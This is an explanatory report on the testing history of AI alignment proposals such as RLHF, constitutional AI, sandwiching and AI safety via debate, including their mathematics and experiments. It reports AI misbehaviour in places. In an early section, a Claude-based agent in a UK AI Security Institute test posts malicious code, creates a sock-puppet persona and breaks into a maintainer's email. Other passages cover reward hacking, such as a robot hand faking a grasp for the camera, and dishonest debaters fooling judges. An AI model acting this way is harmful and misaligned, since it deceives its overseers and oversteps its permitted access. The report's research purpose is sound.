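# Why some AI alignment proposals get tested empirically and others never do

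## What counts as an alignment proposal, and what counts as testing one

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system do what the people responsible for it intend. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". The word "trying" distinguishes alignment from competence. A medical program is misaligned if it reads a scan correctly but then reports whatever earned the most approval in training, whereas a program that misreads the scan because it lacks skill is merely incompetent.

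The problem arises because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training process changes those values until the outputs score well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, that measure is a reward. The system, or agent, acts, a program or a person gives the result a number, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The designers choose the reward, and it may leave out much of what they care about.

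*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the gap using an imaginary robot that cleans offices. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way nobody intended. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room may knock over a vase on the way, which is a side effect. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could still break many other things in the room.

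Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples or rewards so that it behaves in a particular way. The best-known form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. But *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. At the same event, Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute test of an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent posted malicious code on a public software site, created a second persona to vouch for the code, and broke into the project maintainer's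 email, all to complete its assigned challenge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, classifies harmful action in service of an assigned objective as strategic misalignment, but adds that studies have not shown deployed models to hold lasting objectives incompatible with human safety.

An alignment proposal is a stated method for making an AI system reliably do what its overseers intend, with a reason to expect it to work. Descriptions of reward hacking and benchmarks that measure how often models lie are not proposals. The reason has to address two questions, which Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) discusses for each entry. The "outer" question is whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective, and the "inner" question is whether training will produce such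 a model.

The safety a proposal promises usually depends on one claim, its critical assumption. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, describes debate as assuming that, in the limit, true claims are easier to argue compellingly than false ones. If that is wrong, a debate can run smoothly and still persuade the judge of a false claim.

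### From idealised agents to machine learning

The early work was mathematical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released its technical agenda on 23 December 2014 with *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda dealt with idealised agents, reasoners that exist as definitions and equations. Its problems included how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than it is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, chose these problems partly because they thought them tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate theoretical progress.

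Soares and Fallenstein also argued that testing could never be enough, citing an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, was set to design an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design, and a superintelligent system could find far stranger ones. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a formal account of what problem a system is meant to solve, and a second account of why that particular system solves it. They conceded that the second account had to wait for practical smarter-than-human systems, but argued that work on the first could start at once, just as Claude Shannon described chess in terms of trees and backtracking before anyone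 could build a strong chess program.

In a paper eighteen months later, Amodei and colleagues cited the same accidental radio as one of many cases of reward hacking and concluded that the subject needed experiments. The group, which included Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper described MIRI's work as being at "a more philosophical level" and proposed five problems as ready for experiment: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change after training.

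"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed a first experiment for each of its problems that a graduate student could run. For side effects, an agent would move a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently each time, without being told to avoid them. Scalable oversight then meant supervising an agent when checking the true objective often would take too many resources. The paper suggested starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in only a random 10% of attempts, and then moving on to Atari games.

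Christiano made the broader argument that November. He thought researchers might build human-level AI with known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called such a system "prosaic" and urged alignment researchers to make it their main target. He put the chance that people would build human-level AI this way at better than one in ten. Because the methods already existed, researchers could study the problem nearly as well then as they could once powerful systems arrived.

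*What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes two camps that Christiano was responding to. One thought nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. The other, with members at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic systems was probably infeasible. Christiano replied to the second camp that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, and that showing this convincingly would be valuable because developers would then know they had to coordinate on restraint. He granted that nothing was ready to build. For the leading approaches of the day, researchers needed good ideas before they would know which experiments to run.

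The forecast behind prosaic alignment has held up well. *What just happened?* acknowledges that AI has come much closer to general intelligence with no new theory of what intelligence is, but argues that Christiano's framing left out a third possibility, in which theorists come to understand intelligence and use that understanding to align networks that engineers built without it. MIRI moved partway towards prosaic alignment with Taylor et al. (2016), which set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, many of them already of interest to the wider machine-learning community. By about 2018, researchers had made three proposals for scalable oversight: debate, amplification (combining a person with many copies of an AI assistant) and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people to judge the next AI's work.

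### Testing against systems that do not exist

Most of these proposals concern AI systems more capable than their overseers. Hinton, in Field's account, compares the overseer to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. No such systems were available when researchers wrote the proposals, so any experiment had to use an available person or model as a stand-in.

One way to test a proposal was to have people play the AI. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell recommended this for debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), because the machine learning of the day was too limited to play an AI debater, and early experiments on debate did use human debaters. Another way was to choose a weaker overseer. Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 to "sandwich" a model between novices who know less than it does about some task and experts who know more. The novices try to get reliable work out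 of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check how well the novices did only at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified trial at Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialised exams and others about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could ask anything of a knowledgeable chatbot that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

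The trial was small, with five people and 100 questions for each task, but it shows how carefully a stand-in has to be designed. In each group, one person did so well without help (84% against 57% for the others on the exam questions) that Bowman and colleagues left out that person's results, since someone who beats the model cannot play the part of an overseer less capable than the model. An answer key replaced the experts, and the participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it.

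Paul Christiano estimates a roughly one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control.

### Six stages, and what they leave unmeasured

A proposal's test stage is how far it has got. There are six:

1. Stated: someone has described the method in words. Amodei and colleagues floated a "reward autoencoder", which would encourage an agent to act so that an onlooker could read its goal from its behaviour, and left it at a paragraph.
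2. Formalised: the method has a mathematical definition. Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" adjusts an agent's preferences so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent the press of its own off switch. Soares and Fallenstein judged it a partial solution.
3. Tried in a toy setting: researchers run the method in a miniature world, for instance by penalising side effects in small grid environments like those of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).
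4. Tried on language models: the chatbot trial by Bowman and colleagues is an example.
5. Used in training: a developer makes the method part of how it produces a model, as OpenAI did when it used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT.
6. Deployed: the public uses the result, as with ChatGPT.

Proposals skip stages, and some go back to an earlier one. More importantly, the stages track tests of the procedure, which show whether it runs and raises a score. The critical assumption is that the procedure stays safe when the AI is more capable than its overseer, and a proposal can reach the sixth stage without settling this.

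Ordinary machine learning has a small version of the same split. Engineers often train a model on data with distribution $p_0$ and then use it in a setting with a different distribution, $p^*$. A standard correction gives each training example, with input $x$ and correct output $y$, the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that inputs that are more common in the new setting than in the training data count for more. Anyone can confirm that the correction runs, but it relies on the assumption that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, meaning that the relationship between inputs and correct outputs is the same in both settings. To check this, the engineers would need correct outputs from the new setting, which they lack. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption untestable and warn that it could lead to silent failures.

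Scalable oversight became harder to test as its meaning shifted. In the 2016 pole-balancing experiment, the program computes the true reward throughout and hides most of it from the agent, so the researchers can always see how the agent did. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining scalable oversight as supervision that stays effective after models pass broadly human level. Beyond that level, researchers may have no way to get the right answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight, and so struggle to verify that a method for it works.

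Sandwiching avoids the problem by keeping in reserve some people who know the answer, so it works only where such people exist. How far a success carries over depends on whether the gap between novice and model is like the gap between the best experts and a superhuman system, and whether the model is as inclined to mislead as the system it represents. The 2022 chatbot made errors, but nobody had trained it to defend them. Bowman and colleagues therefore saw debate as a harder and more realistic test, because one debater has an incentive to argue for the wrong answer. Failures carry over more easily, because if a method can't help novices manage a fallible chatbot, there is little reason to expect it to help experts manage a system smarter than they are.

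### The choice of cases

This report uses seven proposals, or families of proposals, as cases, with outcomes ranging from deployment to no test at all. RLHF was deployed in products. Researchers have tested debate repeatedly without settling whether it works, and they tested parts of amplification before other methods absorbed it. They have run experiments on easier versions of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the attempt to get a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, were tested early in toy settings, but researchers then lost interest. Work on idealised agents produced definitions and theorems, and parts of it have never been tested experimentally. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model outperforms the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data,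 was designed around an experiment researchers could already run.

These cases were picked for their different outcomes, not at random, so they can show how a proposal came to be tested or neglected, but they cannot show how common each outcome is. They are also not independent, because Christiano contributed to RLHF, amplification and ELK.

Alignment proposals are numerous and hard to count. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts about 800 links into dozens of research agendas. It lists six outputs for the year under debate, four under weak-to-strong generalization and 44 under sparse coding, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a network. These counts are rough, and the reviewers acknowledge that the counts mostly capture work on problems "you can write a paper on already". Ideas dropped before that point leave little trace in any survey, so the published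 record probably understates how many proposals were never tested.

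## Learning from human feedback: the proposal that became a product

RLHF has advanced the furthest of the seven cases. Earlier researchers had trained small systems on human ratings, but the first experiments with large neural networks appeared in June 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, in November 2022.

The method suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a reward for it or demonstrate it. It has three steps:

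1. Collect comparisons. People look at two outputs and choose the better one.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second neural network that gives each output a score. Training adjusts it until its scores predict the choices people made.
3. Train against the reward model. The original system practises by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward, so nobody has to judge every attempt.

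The second step needs a rule that turns scores into predictions. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. If the person does choose A, the training error is small ($-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$). If the person chooses B, the error is about four times as large (1.31), and training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the predicted odds that one beats the other.

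### Robots, games and a backflip

Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered starting with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that testing with real people would be more convincing.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting a second or two. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward.

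The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the real score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The researchers then tried to teach behaviour for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Feedback was cheap even for the games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

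In the first test, the researchers hid a known score from the agent, so they could plot its true performance and see where the method failed. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies became very long. The reward model had captured only part of the game. Collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed largely prevented this.

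### From summaries to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to move quickly to language models, but a prototype in mid-2017 was not good enough to scale up, and OpenAI finished its first language project only in 2019. In that project, the labellers, who were paid to compare outputs, approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with this by training the labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their work. The labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable values) to those written by the original posters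 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points.

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from its score:

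$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ is the summary, $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives that summary, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model would give it. The penalty grows as the model favours text that the original would rarely have written, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same recipe to requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's online interface. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time, which was an efficient way to gather data because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings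 and used reinforcement learning against it to produce InstructGPT.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Improvements in toxicity and bias were less consistent. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was no less biased, and when prompted to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

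The final training of the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss in performance that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing in some of the original training text recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

ChatGPT needed few further changes. OpenAI had also used RLHF on WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the internet. In *What just happened?*, the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo writes that someone on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

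Learning from human feedback went from proposal to product quickly, largely because researchers tested the model in nearly the same way they trained it. They trained it to produce what people preferred, then could immediately check whether it had worked by asking people which outputs they preferred. They could start with hours of labour and a single graphics processor. Each improvement also gave customers something they wanted, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to pay for the next, larger experiment.

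### Replacing labellers with a model

Human labels have their own faults. Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *Constitutional AI* by having a model judge replies instead, guided by about ten written principles.

The researchers began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it would name an app that could do it. They told the model to criticise its answer using one of the principles and then rewrite it, and they fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for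 helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained entirely on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the older assistants had learned from labels that rewarded evasion. Still, AI feedback had matched human feedback on a task where people could check the result.

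Anthropic now uses AI feedback to train its models. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a longer document that grew out of this method and that the company uses at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on both. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Human and AI preferences matter most for tasks that can't be checked this way.

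### Where people cannot judge

RLHF depends on the assumption that whoever compares the outputs can tell which is better. The experiments show that models become more helpful and, less consistently, better behaved when the judges understand the work. The experiments do not cover judges who lack that understanding. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to evaluate, which was sensible quality control but removed the cases that would have tested the assumption. They acknowledged that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but argued that working on existing models at least showed which techniques worked.

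Early systems showed signs of what could go wrong. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes a robot hand from the 2017 project that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the people watching as if it had grasped the object. InstructGPT had a milder version of the problem. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

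An AI judge may understand work that a person cannot, but someone then has to show that the judge can be trusted. Bai and colleagues said that AI supervision could work for more powerful systems only if the supervisor stayed aligned and its abilities kept pace with theirs. Their experiment did not test either condition on answers that crowdworkers could not follow. Christiano had expected simple RLHF to run into trouble when people could no longer judge the work, and he saw it as groundwork for methods such as amplification and debate.

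### The dispute over ChatGPT

If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, then researchers worried about AI risk helped to start a commercial race. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) thought RLHF's role was small. He argued that fine-tuning a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it that way on good dialogues. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because its chat format was convenient and because the public hadn't noticed how capable language models already were.

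Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano accepted that figure as plausible if total investment was $200–500 billion a year. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

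They disagreed more about how much of this to credit to RLHF, and the available comparisons are all imperfect. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only the second had gone through reinforcement learning. But commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI had fine-tuned the first on outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so it too had learned from human feedback.

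Habryka and Ngo both cited Sydney as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. Microsoft launched Sydney in its Bing search engine in early 2023, and it became notorious for hostile replies. But Habryka's account of how Microsoft trained Sydney relied on an outsider's guesses, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it.

Ngo's other evidence was that labellers preferred the small InstructGPT to a model with 175 billion parameters. *What just happened?* describes the larger model as one with supervised fine-tuning, but it was the original GPT-3, so the result is weak evidence about imitation. In a better comparison from the InstructGPT experiments, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate good answers. Beth Barnes, an AI evaluation researcher whom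 Ngo cites, cautioned that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of its particular labellers. This is less of a worry because a separate group that had supplied no training data showed similar preferences. Christiano's "nearly as well" therefore looks too strong, but we can't infer from a preference rate how many people would have used a ChatGPT without RLHF.

Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway, because John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety, and he asked for examples from companies with no link to Christiano's circle. DeepMind is not such an example, since Geoffrey Irving led its RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, after working on the method at OpenAI. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis,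 has also said he expected the approach to fail. Concern about safety may therefore have led researchers to test RLHF sooner than commercial demand would have.

Ngo, who thinks alignment research more broadly has sped up AI, found the work on RLHF hard to distinguish from what a far-sighted developer interested only in capability would have done. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that RLHF had to come first for scientific reasons. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the improvement came from the debating or from the human labels.

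## Debate: repeated tests and an unsettled answer

Debate is meant for cases where RLHF fails because people cannot judge the answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI debaters by rewarding each one for convincing a human judge. The opposing debater has a reason to find and point out the flaw in a bad answer, so the judge does not have to find it.

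Since then researchers have put both people and AI systems in the debaters' seats and the judge's seat, and the results still conflict.

### The game and the theorem

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum. In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers, so both may argue for the same one.

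Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. All the possible replies and counter-replies form a tree far too large to show anyone. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but if both sides choose their best reply at every step, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge a single move in Go can watch two strong players finish a game and count the score.

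The paper's theorem about how much a limited judge could learn this way uses two terms from the theory of computation. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length $n$ of its input, such as $n^2$. Theorists use this as a rough standard for what is practical, since taking $2^n$ steps soon becomes impossible as $n$ grows. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

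Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm $H$, which reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If each makes one statement, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x\, \forall y \;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that there is some statement $x$ for which the judge says yes whatever Bob's reply $y$ is. Longer debates keep alternating:

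$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots \;\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

By a standard result in complexity theory, every question in PSPACE has this form, with a polynomial number of turns. So for any such question, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. A judge who hears one unopposed argument can settle only questions in NP, those whose yes answers have proofs that are quick to check.

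Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

1. Alice must say how many lie in each half. She claims four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two (11 and 13). Bob challenges the second half.
2. Alice splits her three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second.
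3. Alice claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges the latter.
4. Alice now has to claim that 15 or 16 is prime. She picks 15, Bob challenges it, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

The judge added a few small numbers and checked whether one was prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so about a thousand rounds would settle a claim about every number up to $2^{1000}$.

Irving and colleagues described the theorem as an analogy, because it assumes optimal play and a judge that never misapplies the rule. The case for using debate on real systems rests on what they called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. One of their worries was belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

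### From pixels to physics problems

Irving and colleagues simulated superior reasoning ability by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. Most later experiments did the same.

The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other committed to a false one. The judge had learned to read digits from a few random pixels, and with six of them it was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. A picture counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies. Accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4% when the lying debater could change its answer during the game.

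The debaters in this test searched through possible moves with full access to the judge instead of learning to debate, and neither could misreport a pixel. The result therefore shows that the honest side has an advantage when evidence can't be faked and play is close to optimal.

The OpenAI researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. A liar who calls a cat's green eye a blade of grass must then explain why there is no green just above or below it. Lying was extremely difficult in informal play. Irving and colleagues pointed out that someone could believe that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

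Beth Barnes then ran more ambitious experiments at OpenAI, with people as debaters, as Irving and Askell recommended in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". Irving described them on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The debaters argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes and her colleagues found ways for the dishonest debater to win, changed the rules to prevent them, and ran more debates. The rule changes worked several times, until the team found a strategy they could not block. The dishonest debater made a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error neither debater could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it.

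Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a debate about whether a bridge design is safe, Alice might present a hundred calculations, all of which have to be right for her conclusion to follow. One contains an error, but neither debater knows which. The judge has time to check only one calculation, so Bob has to guess which to challenge. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the judge finds a correct calculation and Alice wins with a false conclusion. Letting Bob win by saying that there must be an error somewhere wouldn't solve the problem, because he could say the same about a hundred correct calculations.

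In the prime-counting game, Bob never had to guess because he always knew which half of the range contained the false count. For very large ranges, he would need the unlimited computing power that the 2018 theorem assumes. Real debaters, including superhuman ones, will have limited computing power. Irving said on the podcast that there is still no good solution to this problem.

### New rules for the game

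Theorists responded by looking for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power could still win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original framework did not, but they work for a narrower class of problems.

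In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to address obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob's probability is most wrong, and the debate continues there. Bob no longer has to find the error. For the bridge, he could give each of the hundred calculations a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, so Bob can cast doubt on the design without locating the mistake.

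If Bob had said 99.9% for each calculation, the chance that all were right would be about 90%. This approach has trouble here because the verdict depends on differences too small for anyone to estimate reliably. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the sub-claims.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim, and Bob either picks a sub-claim to challenge or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If in fact no more than half do, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, and every one of these is among the two-thirds she counted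 as supportive. Bob picks one of those at random and has at least this chance of catching her:

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If checking a paper takes another debate of the same kind, for three levels in all, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. With 99 papers at each level, checking everything would require examining 970,299 claims, while about 64 repeated debates would be enough, on average, to expose the lie.

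But if Alice counts only 50 of the 99 papers as supportive, a single misreported paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object to such a fragile argument. He could make the same objection to the hundred bridge calculations, even if all of them were correct. An honest Alice would then have to find a less fragile argument for the bridge, and there may not be one.

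The new guarantee is stronger in other ways. Under prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on how Alice cheats, and the guarantee holds only on average across questions. Under the new protocol, following the rules honestly is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do better on these problems if it can only look up human judgments, with no information about how people reach them. To cover more fragile arguments, theorists would have to make assumptions about how people judge.

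Other recent theory concerns the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much human oversight a debate uses. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier proofs assume the debaters already know what the judge accepts, when they would have to learn it. They constructed cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found that for some problems, the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge errs $k$ times, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $d \times k$. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how typical they are.

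In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The training had almost no effect. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and in a sample transcript the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their experiment can't establish this, since the models had between one and eight billion parameters, the debates were shallow and the rewards were noisy. They also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

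### When the judge cannot see the text

Language models made it practical to test debate on ordinary questions. Many of these tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as short stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for and against possible answers, in debates of one or two turns. The judges also had a short time to look at the story, and the arguments did not make them significantly more accurate.

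A year later Michael and colleagues used the same questions and found that debate did help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) lists three differences that might explain the change. The judges in the later study could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and could decide when to end the debate. The quality of the debaters also mattered, since strong human debaters helped the judges but GPT-4 did not.

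Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, that judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, as one would expect if skill at arguing helps the honest side more. The debates were about a story that the judges could not see, but a program checked the debaters' quotations against it. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write several versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to persuade. In some debates, another model that could read the story criticised the draft so that the debater could improve it.

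These studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy is meant to resemble ordinary human feedback, where nobody argues the other side. Researchers often assign the consultant an answer at random, so with two possible answers it defends the wrong one half the time. In those cases the judge hears a capable argument for a false answer and no rebuttal, so debate can beat consultancy without being very good.

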